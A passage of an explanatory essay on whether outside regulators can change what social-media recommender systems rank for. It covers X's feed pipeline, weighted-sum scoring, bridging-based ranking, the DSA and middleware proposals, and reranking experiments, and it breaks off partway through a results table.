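# Can the objectives of recommender systems be regulated from outside?

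## How a feed is ranked, and what regulating it from outside can mean

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees on an online service, such as the posts in a Facebook feed, the videos YouTube suggests, or the products on an Amazon page. Amazon introduced the first widely known one in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies adopted the technique later, according to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In 2010 Facebook still ordered its feed with a short formula whose weights engineers set by hand, and Twitter (now X) showed posts in roughly chronological order until 2016.

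A recommender's ranking objective is the quantity that the company builds it to maximize. On most large platforms this is mainly engagement, meaning measured user activity such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Regulating the objective from outside means getting a platform to rank for something else, or for something in addition, when its owners have not chosen to. A legislature might want true posts to rank above false ones, or posts that political opponents both approve of to rank above posts that divide them. Whether such a rule can work depends partly on how a feed is produced and which step the rule affects.

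### From millions of posts to one screen

X is the easiest large platform to understand because the company publishes much of its code. The system builds a new "For You" feed each time a user opens it.

A recommender system begins by gathering candidate posts. X (2026) describes two sources. A component named Thunder fetches recent posts from the accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, searches all other posts. It represents the user's past activity and each post as lists of numbers, then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then discard duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked or muted accounts. They also discard posts more than 48 hours old, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press account of the code X released that August. Narayanan estimates that a few hundred candidates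 remain on a typical platform. Platforms narrow the pool this way because scoring every post carefully would take far too long. This also limits what regulating the later steps can achieve, since no change in the ranking can help a post that was never fetched.

Next, a trained model estimates how likely the user is to take each of a number of actions on each candidate post. X lists fifteen, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering over the post, following its author, muting the author and reporting the post. The model learns from implicit signals, which are preferences inferred from behaviour. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos. In effect, the model works out how similar users reacted to similar posts. Its predictions are good enough to sort posts by across millions of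 people, but they are still poor for any one person. On most platforms, users engage with less than 1% of what the system recommends, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

The system then combines the predictions into one score per post and sorts the posts by score. Finally, it applies rules that reorder or remove posts. X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so any rule about the overall mix has to be applied after scoring. Antipov gives the settings from August 2026. X multiplied the scores of posts from accounts the user did not follow by 0.75. It lowered the score of each additional post by the same author, but never to less than a quarter of the original, and a separate program spaced out similar posts. Safety filters kept posts with certain labels, such as spam, out of the feeds of users who did not follow the author, but followers could still see them.

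### The score

The combining step is mostly addition. With room for a value other than engagement, the formula is:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of an action) + (weight × value score)

The first part is standard. X's documentation gives its final score as this kind of weighted sum, and Facebook's 2018 formula for "meaningful social interactions" was also a weighted sum, adjusted for how close the user was to the poster. The value score in the second part is a number that represents some quality of the post other than engagement.

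Suppose a platform is deciding which of two posts to show a user first. Post A has a 0.05 chance of getting a like and a 0.04 chance of getting a reply. Post B has a 0.08 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply. The platform gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. Post A then scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45, and post B scores 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18, so A goes first. Now add a bridging score, which is high when people who usually disagree both approve of a post. A gets 0.1 and B gets 0.8, and the platform gives this score a weight of 0.5. A's total becomes 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 and B's becomes 0.18 + 0.40 = 0.58, so B goes first.

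| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Engagement part | Bridging score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Post B | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.58 |

B now leads. The users, the posts and the predictions are all as they were; one extra term has reversed the order.

The company chooses the weights, and the ranking depends on them. If a reply counted no more than a like, A and B would tie at 0.09 on engagement alone, so A's whole engagement lead comes from the decision to count replies ten times as much. The size of the bridging weight matters as much as its presence. Below about 0.39, A stays on top, and a platform could truthfully report that it ranks for bridging while this pair of posts appeared in the old order. A rule that fixes one weight does little unless it also constrains the others. If a regulator fixed the bridging weight at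 0.5, the platform could double its two engagement weights to 2 and 20, and A would lead again with 0.95 to B's 0.76.

The ten-to-one ratio is realistic. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* that when X published its working weights in August 2026, a reply counted for about 5 points and a like for 0.5. Copying a post's link counted for about 20. Negative actions had much larger weights, including −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for reporting a post. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of what people did. Some readers concluded instead that a single report wiped out 468 likes, and Antipov relates that X's developers added a note the next day to correct them. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the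 like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012.

These figures go out of date quickly. Mick, a user who reads each release of the code, reported in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by December 2026 a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" had a weight of −55.72. The weight for "not interested" had taken three intermediate values since August. Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, notes that platforms often adjust their weights, so a published table is useful only while the company keeps it current. Any law that named particular numbers would have the same problem.

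Platforms already use value scores. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) drew on a workshop with people from seven major platforms and found that most platforms already gave substantial weight to measures of quality. YouTube marks down videos that its models classify as sensationalist, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". A term in the score can also come from users' survey answers. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey in which users, in a random sample of viewing sessions, rated how well a video matched their interests on a scale of 1 to 5. Meta trained an additional model layer on the answers. The companies themselves chose these terms and how much each should count.

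### Code, launch tests and commercial aims

Saying that a platform "maximizes engagement" can mean several things. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels of objective. The lowest is the ranking function, the weighted sum in the code. Above it are the launch measures. A team tests a change to the feed on some users for a week or two and looks at clicks, views and quality before deciding whether to release it. The third level is the team's goals for the half-year or year, which it checks against a holdout group of users who did not receive the new features. At the top are the figures the whole company steers by, such as revenue and the number of daily users.

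A regulator who changes the code has therefore changed only the lowest level. If a law put the bridging term into the formula but left the launch tests alone, engineers would still propose changes to the candidate search, the prediction models and the other weights, and managers would still release the ones that raise activity. Cunningham notes in *Ranking by Engagement* that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement. After a few dozen such releases, the bridging term might have little effect on the ranking, even though nobody had set out to weaken it. This is why it helps to think of the optimizer as the trained models together with the people and processes in the company that tune the feed towards its objective.

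Conversely, companies sometimes rewrite their code in pursuit of the same commercial aim. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, which filled the site with misleading thumbnails. It then began using viewing time. Clicks fell at first, but more users came back in the long run. In October 2026 Elon Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether users finish reading, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported. Both are real changes to the objective in the code, but they replace one kind of engagement with another.

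### Why engagement became the usual target

Companies rank feeds by engagement mainly because they can measure it for every post within seconds. A company may want revenue, loyal users or even a healthier public life, but a program can't use these goals directly to choose which post to show one person. Nobody knows how to trace the effect of that single choice on whether the person is still a user next year. Narayanan describes engagement as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for goals that the system cannot measure directly.

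Engagement has also served the companies well as a proxy. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and those users saw roughly 38% fewer posts a day than the rest, according to a 2022 analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Several other platforms told the workshop about similar long-running experiments, with effects that lasted for months or years. These comparisons somewhat overstate the value of engagement, because the ranked feeds also used many other terms. The results show how the full ranking system performs against a chronological feed, but they don't show how much of the gain came from predicted engagement.

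Advertising also helps explain why platforms rank feeds to increase use. As Cooper and Chapman point out in *Making Recommender Systems Work for People*, more use gives a platform a larger audience to sell to advertisers. A platform that depends on advertising has little reason to look for a different target while this one is profitable.

In Lawfare, a group of people with long experience inside the companies argue that this account is too simple. They say that engagement alone does not explain how ranking systems work, and that a company that wants to last has to look after the health of its platform. The quality terms and surveys described above support their first point. But ranking is still based mainly on predicted engagement, and the companies decide how much engagement to give up for quality.

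The proxy can fail because what people do can differ from what they say they want. A stated preference is one that a user expresses through a setting, a survey or a direct request. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that Twitter's users did not prefer the political tweets that its engagement-based algorithm picked for them. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged in 2018 that the closer a Facebook post comes to breaking the rules, the more people engage with it on average, even when they say afterwards that they did not like it.

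### Accuracy, deliberation and bridging

Proposals for a different objective mostly name one of three aims, and it is easy to run them together.

A feed that ranks for accuracy puts items with true factual claims above items with false ones. No platform can check every claim before it ranks a post, so the score comes from a proxy, such as fact-checkers' labels, which Facebook has used, or a judgement about how authoritative the source is. Much content, including most jokes and opinions, makes no checkable claim, so an accuracy score can't help rank it.

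Deliberation concerns the quality of public discussion. A feed that ranks for it favours posts and replies in which people give reasons, respond to what others have actually written and treat opponents as worth answering. The word has another meaning in this field, which can cause confusion. Cooper and Chapman want platforms to serve users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences", by which they mean what a person would want from a feed on reflection. Someone might decide on reflection to see only recipes, and a feed that followed this deliberative preference would contribute nothing to public deliberation.

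Bridging means favouring items approved by people who usually disagree with one another. Its best-known application is Community Notes, the system by which X's users attach corrections to posts. The Knight-Georgetown Institute gives the example of Sparkable, a small non-profit platform that promotes posts rated highly by users who have disagreed on other topics. The Institute also counts Dailymotion, a video platform, because it reordered its home feed to include videos with strong or different opinions on subjects the user already enjoyed. Dailymotion's design is not bridging in the strict sense, because it shows people the other side without requiring, as Sparkable does, that both sides approve.

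The aims can conflict. An accurate report of a politician's crime may win approval from only one side and so score badly on bridging. A video of a dog on a skateboard may please everyone without prompting any deliberation. Two people can reason with each other patiently and in good faith from a false statistic. A law that required "healthier" feeds without choosing among these aims would leave the choice to the platform.

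### Where an outsider can act

The most direct approach is to regulate the objective itself by requiring or forbidding a term in the formula. Such a rule is hard to draft because a term's effect depends on its size relative to the other terms, as the two-post example shows. There may also be no separate weight for a rule to apply to, since some recommenders, as Cooper and Chapman note, produce the ranking score with a neural network instead of a weighted sum.

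An outsider can instead restrict the signals. The usual target is profiling, the automated processing of personal data to infer someone's interests or traits. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to offer at least one recommender that doesn't use it. Such a rule changes the predictions but not the weights. Post A's 0.04 chance of a reply from this user would become something like the average chance of a reply from any user. The feed would be less personal, but it could still put the post that provokes the most replies at the top.

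Most people keep the default feed. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms no more than a few percent of users use the ranking controls. They cite an internal Meta document from 2021 about a feature that hides the number of likes on posts. When the feature was off by default, 0.72% of users turned it on; when it was on by default, 35% left it on. A rule that only adds an option is therefore much weaker than a rule that changes the default, even if both rules offer the same two feeds.

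Interface rules govern the features around the ranking, such as buttons, counters, autoplay, and the number of taps it takes to find the alternative feed. They affect the objective indirectly, because the objective depends on data collected through the interface. For example, X can rank a post higher when people copy its link only because it can record that they did.

A regulator could also set a measurable outcome and let the company decide how to achieve it. The company might have to show, for instance, that fewer teenagers received unwanted messages from strangers. Cooper and Chapman propose that platforms share summary results from long-term holdout groups, so that outsiders could see whether a year of product changes had left users better or worse off. Regulating outcomes avoids arguments about ranking weights, but the outcome has to be narrow enough for the company to influence. Participants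 in the workshop thought that reducing unwanted contact was a feasible target and that improving general well-being was a very hard one.

The law can also require a company to assess what harm its recommender may do, take steps against it and submit to audits, which is the DSA's main approach to very large platforms. This risk process covers every level from the code to the company's goals but prescribes nothing definite at any of them. Verfassungsblog's *Action Recommended* (2023) urges platforms to disclose the key metrics their systems optimize for, because outside experts have little to examine without them. Griffin argues, more fundamentally, in *The Law and Political Economy of Online Visibility* that managing risks one by one leaves in place the commercial logic that determines what people see.

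Finally, an outsider can bypass the company's ranking with a re-ranker, a program that reorders, removes or adds posts in the finished feed before the user sees it. A browser extension can do this on the user's own computer. If X places post A above post B, the extension can compute its own bridging scores and swap the two posts when B scores higher. It needs neither access to X's weights nor X's consent to a new objective. Unless it adds posts of its own, however, it can work only with the posts the platform delivers, which the platform's optimizer still selects for engagement.

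## Three views of what a mandate can achieve

People who agree that engagement is a poor target for a feed still disagree about what a law could do. Some want legislators to make platforms rank for something else by default. Sceptics answer that a company could obey such a rule and barely change its feed. Others would leave the ranking formula alone and regulate who supplies the feed, which features surround it, or how much harm it does. Some people hold more than one view. Katarzyna Szymielewicz, in *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, wants the EU both to make platforms change their ranking and to let outsiders take it over. Some of the sceptics' best arguments come from people who would like a mandate to work.

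### Setting the objective by rule

One argument for a mandate is that recommender systems influence what people post. Attention brings money, status and votes, so politicians, journalists and entertainers learn to produce whatever a feed rewards. If a feed ranks by engagement and attacks on opponents draw engagement, more people will write attacks, and people who write measured posts will lose their audience. In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, a 2022 report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Aviv Ovadya concludes that recommenders set the rewards for a whole society.

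This is why Ovadya would rather change the default ranking than remove more content. Moderators deal with posts one at a time, and removing a post leaves the incentive to write the next one. If division and hatred stopped earning attention, Ovadya expects people would produce much less of both and platforms would need far less moderation. Meta has paid a single contractor over $500 million a year for that work. Bridging can also work where moderation is weakest. Software often handles local languages poorly in the regions where recommenders do the most harm, but a platform can compute a bridging score from who approved of what, without analyzing the post's text.

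Ovadya wants governments to make platforms measure how much they reward division, publish the results, and give bridging enough weight to cancel those rewards out. In Ovadya's view, any law on ranking should include bridging, and it should not prescribe chronological feeds or let users pick any ranking they like unless someone can show that these don't reward division. A chronological feed is still a ranking, and it favours whoever posts most. Ovadya doesn't trust companies or incumbent politicians to choose what feeds reward, and would leave that decision to citizens' assemblies. In these, a representative sample of the affected population hears from experts and interested parties before deciding. Ovadya accepts that an assembly might reject bridging.

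In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) describe the aim of bridging as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides, without making everyone agree. They concede that a feed optimized more for bridging is optimized less for engagement, and leave open how much the two conflict. They argue that large companies are less likely to adopt bridging unless it is profitable, costs nothing, or comes with sustained outside pressure or regulation. They add that bridging is hardest to sustain when platforms compete for attention and easiest in a monopoly. This is an argument for a rule that binds every large platform at once, since no company would then lose users to a rival that had not changed its feed.

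The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes a different objective, long-term user value, meaning what people would want from a feed on reflection. Platforms would have to rank for it by default, even if this reduced short-term engagement. If a platform didn't know what minors valued in the long term, it would have to give them a non-personalized feed. The Institute compares an engagement-based feed to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest was eating on impulse and had meant to eat better. Removing content would not solve this problem, because nothing is wrong with any one chip; the host has to stop assuming that an empty bowl means the guest wants more.

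The Knight-Georgetown Institute's demands also cover launch decisions and team goals. Its experts want platforms to publish the measures they use to judge product teams, as well as the ranking weights. They want the holdout results that platforms publish to cover at least twelve months and be independently audited. They reason that a company won't keep making changes that leave users less satisfied than the holdout group if the comparison is public.

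Panoptykon, the Polish digital-rights group where Szymielewicz works, wants the most extensive changes. Szymielewicz drafted *Safe by Default*, a briefing for People vs Big Tech. It proposes that platforms turn profiling off by default and build feeds from the interests users declare and the feedback they deliberately give. Ranking would favour bridging signals and, on sensitive topics, credible and transparent sources. Platforms would also slow down sharing and drop infinite scroll and autoplay.

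Panoptykon argues against relying on removal partly because it is too slow. On the night of 10 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and posts blaming Ukraine spread on Polish social media. One research group counted 200 to 300 mentions of the Russian version of events a minute, and about 200,000 in all. Moderators cannot check posts one by one at that rate, whereas a change in ranking affects all of them together. Szymielewicz points out that platforms can make such changes quickly. Around the 2020 US election, Facebook introduced 63 temporary measures, including showing likely hate speech and incitement to fewer people. Facebook's measures are weaker evidence that such changes work, because outsiders still know little about what the company altered or what effect it had.

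### Why a mandate might not bind

Suppose the law requires a bridging weight of 0.5. With a weight of 1 for likes and 10 for replies, post B from the earlier example leads post A by 0.58 to 0.50. The law doesn't cover replies, so the platform raises the reply weight to 20.

| | Like part | Reply part | Bridging part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Post B | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.68 |

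A leads again, and the platform has complied with the law as written. It didn't need to double the weight, since anything above about 12.7 puts A back on top. On a platform that adjusts its weights as often as X does, an increase of that size would look routine.

A regulator could respond by requiring the bridging weight to be at least one-twentieth of the reply weight. With a reply weight of 20, the bridging weight would have to be 1, and B would lead by 1.08 to 0.95. The company could then return to its original weights and add a new term, such as the chance that a user copies the post's link. If that chance is 1% for A and 0.2% for B, a weight of 20 adds 0.20 to A and only 0.04 to B, and A leads by 0.70 to 0.62. Or the company could keep the original weights and change the scale of the bridging score. If A's score became 0.4 and B's 0.5, B would still rank higher on bridging, but A would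 lead overall by 0.65 to 0.43. The company could also change the candidate search so that it fetched fewer posts like B.

None of this requires bad faith, since ordinary launch tests would favour any change that recovered engagement lost to the bridging term.

Ovadya's version of the mandate is harder to evade because it requires a result instead of a number. Bridging must have enough weight to cancel the rewards for division. If A's lead came from divisiveness and the platform doubled the reply weight, it would have to raise the bridging weight to about 0.81 to keep B in front. But someone has to measure the rewards for division, and the company has most of the data.

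Sceptics next point to this difference in knowledge. Companies run the candidate search and the prediction models on their own machines and control which experiments outsiders can perform. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, cite early audits under the DSA that found significant gaps between the ranking criteria that platforms document and what researchers can observe. They also cite a 2023 account of YouTube's "integrity layers", which the company added to its system under regulatory pressure. YouTube reportedly designed them in ways that limited their effect on viewing time. This is a single second-hand report, but it fits what sceptics would expect.

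*Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2020) models a company that picks, from all the feeds that would pass an audit, the one with the highest reward, which might be engagement, satisfaction or a mixture. Having to pass can reduce that reward, but the paper shows that the loss can be small, for instance when the company can pass by adding enough diverse content. Supporters of regulation will welcome this because a company that loses little has less reason to fight the rule, while sceptics will suspect that such a company has changed almost nothing. Deciding between these views requires knowing how closely the audit's test matches what the legislature wanted.

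Companies can also satisfy the wording of a rule without serving its purpose. The DSA requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and to make any options for changing them easy to reach. *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*, by Reviglio and Fabbri, reports that platforms have mostly taken this to mean they must make existing controls accessible but need not create any. They published explanations but added little user control, which the paper calls "transparency washing". A bridging score has the same weakness. Ovadya and Thorburn themselves warn that a platform could raise it by promoting puppy videos, which people on all sides enjoy but which do nothing for political discussion.

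A rule can also fail because the behaviour it targets moves elsewhere. *Misinformation Regulation in the Presence of Competition between Social Media Platforms* (2024) models a source of misleading messages that can choose between two platforms, one of which limits deceit. A limit that is too loose leaves the source's behaviour unchanged, while one that is too tight makes the source move to the other platform and take some followers along. If the regulated platform is so valuable that the source would stay even if it had to be entirely honest, any limit works. The model therefore offers weaker support for scepticism about regulation when a law covers the dominant platforms together.

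Some sceptics doubt that ranking is the main problem, partly because of user demand. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, the researcher Jonathan Stray argues that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it, and that people spend more time on things that matter to them. If so, people may scroll past what a feed that ranks for deliberation shows them.

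The other reason is the structure of the network. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated a platform with 500 users who could post, repost and follow one another, each played by a language model with a personality based on American survey data. Over 10,000 steps the users sorted themselves by party, with about 92% of follows staying within the same political group. A tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts, and more partisan users had slightly more followers. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies. Chronological order spread attention much more evenly but strengthened the link between partisanship and influence. A ranking they called bridging weakened that link and reduced follows within the group to about 87%, but concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts. Showing people more posts from the other party had little effect.

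Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms, because people repost what provokes them and find new accounts to follow through reposts. Their basic simulation doesn't quite show this, because half of each user's feed consisted of popular posts by strangers, which stood in for algorithmic amplification. The chronological version is the better test because it removed that amplification, and users still sorted themselves by party. The remedies were also milder than they sound. They changed only the half of the feed that came from strangers, and the "bridging" score rated the text of posts for empathy and reasoning, which is closer to measuring deliberation than approval across divides. Larooij and Törnberg call the findings a starting point because simulated users are hard to check against real ones.

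*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), whose authors include a Meta researcher, reports a newer simulation with a contrasting result. Its 13,835 simulated users read real posts from X, and they engaged more with news when the researchers added verified news to their feeds, moved news towards the top, or attached cues from celebrities. Moving news up had the largest effect. The two simulations are compatible because this one measured what users did with a type of post, while the earlier one measured whom they followed and who gained influence. Ranking might easily change engagement but have almost no effect on follows and influence. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute likewise attributes many of social media's problems to users and algorithms together, rather than to either alone.

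### Regulating something else

If a company can always steer its ranking back towards engagement, a law could let someone else do the ranking. In the second part of *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, Szymielewicz predicts that officials will avoid risks, courts will read the DSA narrowly and platforms will evade the rules that remain. The essay therefore proposes opening the platforms to independent recommenders. A platform would still host posts and follower lists but would have to give other providers access to both, and users would choose whose ranking they saw. These providers could do more than the browser extensions described earlier because they could search the platform's posts themselves. The platform also could no longer use the reweighting trick, because its own weights would not determine the feed.

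The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2021 under the name "middleware". Reviglio (2025) reports in *Making Media Pluralism Work in the Age of Algorithms* that more than 60 organizations and academics signed a call for "algorithmic pluralism" in Le Monde in September 2024. The social network Bluesky lets its users choose among feeds from different providers. For the big platforms, Szymielewicz looks first to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which already requires the largest messaging services to work with competitors and could be extended to social networks.

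Ovadya objects that letting people choose their feeds helps readers but does little to change what writers gain from division. If many people choose feeds that flatter their own side, politicians will still profit from writing for those feeds. Fukuyama and colleagues admitted that middleware might divide Americans further, but thought concentrated platform power was the greater danger. As a compromise, Ovadya suggests letting people use any ranking that gives bridging a high weight, much as they may buy any car that meets safety standards. That would bring back the mandate, with many providers to inspect instead of a few.

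Tools that work for users also depend on permission from the companies whose products they run on. Gamba and colleagues describe how Google announced new requirements for extensions to its Chrome browser in 2019. Extensions used to have a flexible way of intercepting web traffic. Under the new system they must declare their filtering rules in advance, and Google caps the number of rules. Extension developers disagree about how much blocking power they lost, but users who want the old tools in full have to switch browsers. Google did this without banning any ad blocker, and a platform could restrict an outside recommender in the same way, so supporters of third-party feeds want a legal right of access.

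Anyone can check whether an app follows rules about its features. A regulator can open the app and see whether autoplay is on, without access to a model's weights. Lisa Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes*, calls for an end to autoplay and infinite scrolling, and for binding design standards that companies would have to prove they meet. But limits on autoplay and scrolling wouldn't change how a feed ranks posts, even if it stopped after twenty.

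Duties to assess and reduce harm cover ranking, but Dittmer sees a weakness in the DSA's version: regulators rely on platforms' reports about themselves and must then prove a breach without clear standards. The think tank interface warns that the DSA's rules on audits and risk assessments will be useless without a structured auditing process that involves more than the company and its paid auditor.

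Advocates of strict regulation also have doubts about relying on user choice. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), speaking for the digital-rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, criticizes the Digital Fairness Act. The European Commission proposed this consumer law in November 2026. The Commission recognizes in the draft that features such as autoplay and uninterrupted scrolling can encourage compulsive use, but mostly requires companies to provide an off switch. It considered making companies turn these features off by default and decided against it, partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, in which tiresome controls frustrate users and the industry uses their frustration to argue for weaker law. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who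 supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. This figure leaves out everyone who opposed EU action, so it is weak evidence of what the public as a whole prefers.

Supporters of third-party feeds reply that choosing a provider takes much less work than managing a page of settings. *Algorithmic plurality*, by ARTICLE 19 and People vs Big Tech, proposes that platforms ask new users who should curate their feed, and offer their own ranking only as an opt-in. The user would choose once, and the provider would curate the feed from then on. The low use of existing ranking controls doesn't refute this, because people can ignore a settings page but would have to answer a question at sign-up. They might still pick the most familiar name. The law would also have to decide what happens to the billions of existing users who never choose, which is the same question about defaults that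 supporters of a mandate want it to answer.

The options also have to be worth choosing. Szymielewicz writes that most of the non-profiling feeds platforms offer under the DSA are chronological or show whatever is popular, and that many people who try them switch back. Companies can then say that users prefer ranking by engagement. The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes that platforms rank these feeds by what users in general value over the long term. This would make users' choices a fairer test of what they prefer, and it would again require a rule about the objective.

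### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions of fact and principle.

If the order of a feed has little effect on what people believe or how they feel about opponents, there is less reason to mandate a new objective and less to gain from outside providers. Simulations can help researchers choose what to test, but only experiments on real users can measure the effect.

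Nieman Lab published a claim that engagement sometimes drops when a platform tests a healthier ranking, then recovers and ends up higher, but that companies usually cancel the test too soon to find out. If that is right, a mandate mainly forces companies to wait for engagement to recover. If the loss is permanent, they will always have a reason to look for a way around the rule.

*Can a program score the values?* *Bridging Systems* cites a study in which one intervention made people less hostile to the other party but more supportive of partisan violence. A platform that measured only hostility would have counted it as a success. A post that appeals to a prejudice shared by left and right could also get a high bridging score.

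Platforms have responded to some legal duties by producing new documents and adding settings. Supporters of a mandate need cases in which a legal duty changed the order of posts in the feed that most people use.

*May states choose the values?* Clyde (2022) objected to an early version of Ovadya's bridging proposal in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, and Ovadya grants that heavy-handed bridging might hamper necessary activism. This worry grows when a government sets the weight given to bridging. A law that only opens platforms to other recommenders avoids most of the problem, because the state need not favour any particular ranking.

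The reweighting argument is strongest when a regulator checking compliance can see only the weight that the law fixed. A regulator who could compare what users saw before and after the platform's other changes would notice that A was back on top.

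## Experiments that changed what feeds rank for

For some years the best evidence on ranking and politics came from Meta's own platforms, and it suggested that ranking had little effect on political attitudes. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users and surveyed them about politics. Guess and colleagues replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones, and in a separate test showed people as few reshared posts as possible. Nyhan and colleagues moved posts from sources that shared the user's politics lower in the feed. The results, published in 2023, showed that none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chronological feed did change the political content people saw,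 and that they used the platforms less. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that Facebook also made emergency changes to its ordinary ranking after the election, which complicates the comparison.

These null results are evidence against the idea that any departure from engagement ranking will calm people down. They are weaker evidence about the effects of a mandate for accuracy, deliberation or bridging, because none of the tests ranked for those things. A chronological feed ranks by recency instead of engagement, and a feed with fewer like-minded sources can still contain the angriest posts from the other side.

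Later researchers chose feed changes that they thought might affect hostility. Most of them measured affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other side. Researchers usually measure this with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Browser extensions let researchers run such tests without a company's permission. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used one on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes that the researchers regard as threats to democracy, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to working across party lines. A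 post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a 2024 preprint of the study, reports that about one in ten posts in participants' ordinary feeds met this standard.

Two experiments with a total of 1,256 people ran side by side for ten days. For the first three days, nobody's feed changed. Then, in one experiment with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a random group and left the control group's feeds alone. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts it had collected from other participants' feeds.

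People who saw 91% fewer hostile posts than the control group ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party. People who saw 23% more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Each result only just passes the usual test of statistical significance, and the 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The two results are more convincing together than either is alone, because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not adjusting their answers to please the researchers.

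Moving hostile posts down also reduced anger by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, as measured by small surveys inside the feed. A survey after the experiment found no lasting change in emotions.

Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in time on X, posting, likes or reposts, and they infer that any effect on engagement would be small. But their figures are also consistent with a larger effect. People with less hostile feeds liked 4.15% of posts, against 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, against 0.74%. These falls of about a sixth and more than a third may be due to chance, but a company would want a much larger test before ignoring them. However, hostile posts drew no more engagement than other political posts, so a platform that moved them down in favour of calmer political posts might lose little engagement.

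### Five new rankings on three platforms

Ten days on one site can't show whether such an effect lasts or holds elsewhere. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) compared five rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to one of the five or to a control group that kept the platforms' own ranking. When a participant opened one of the sites on a computer, a browser extension sent the first batch of posts, usually about 50, to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts. The control group's posts also went through the server but kept their original order, so that everyone's feed loaded with the same delay.

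The rankings differed in how much they changed:

- Uprank Bridging sorted posts and comments by the average of six scores, for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic used the same scores but subtracted others for insults, threats, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar traits.
- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with posts that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
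- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that cut against party stereotypes, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable and politically varied news outlets, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed.

The two Uprank rankings gave engagement no weight within each batch. Posts moved about 15 places on average in a batch of 50. But the platforms still chose the batch, mainly for engagement. Only Diverse Approval aimed at bridging in the strict sense, and it relied on a model to predict whether both sides would approve. The Uprank scores rate the wording of a post.

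The researchers committed in advance to pooling the five rankings and comparing them with the control group. The table gives the pooled result and the result for each ranking. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization (standard deviations) | User experience (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
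| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
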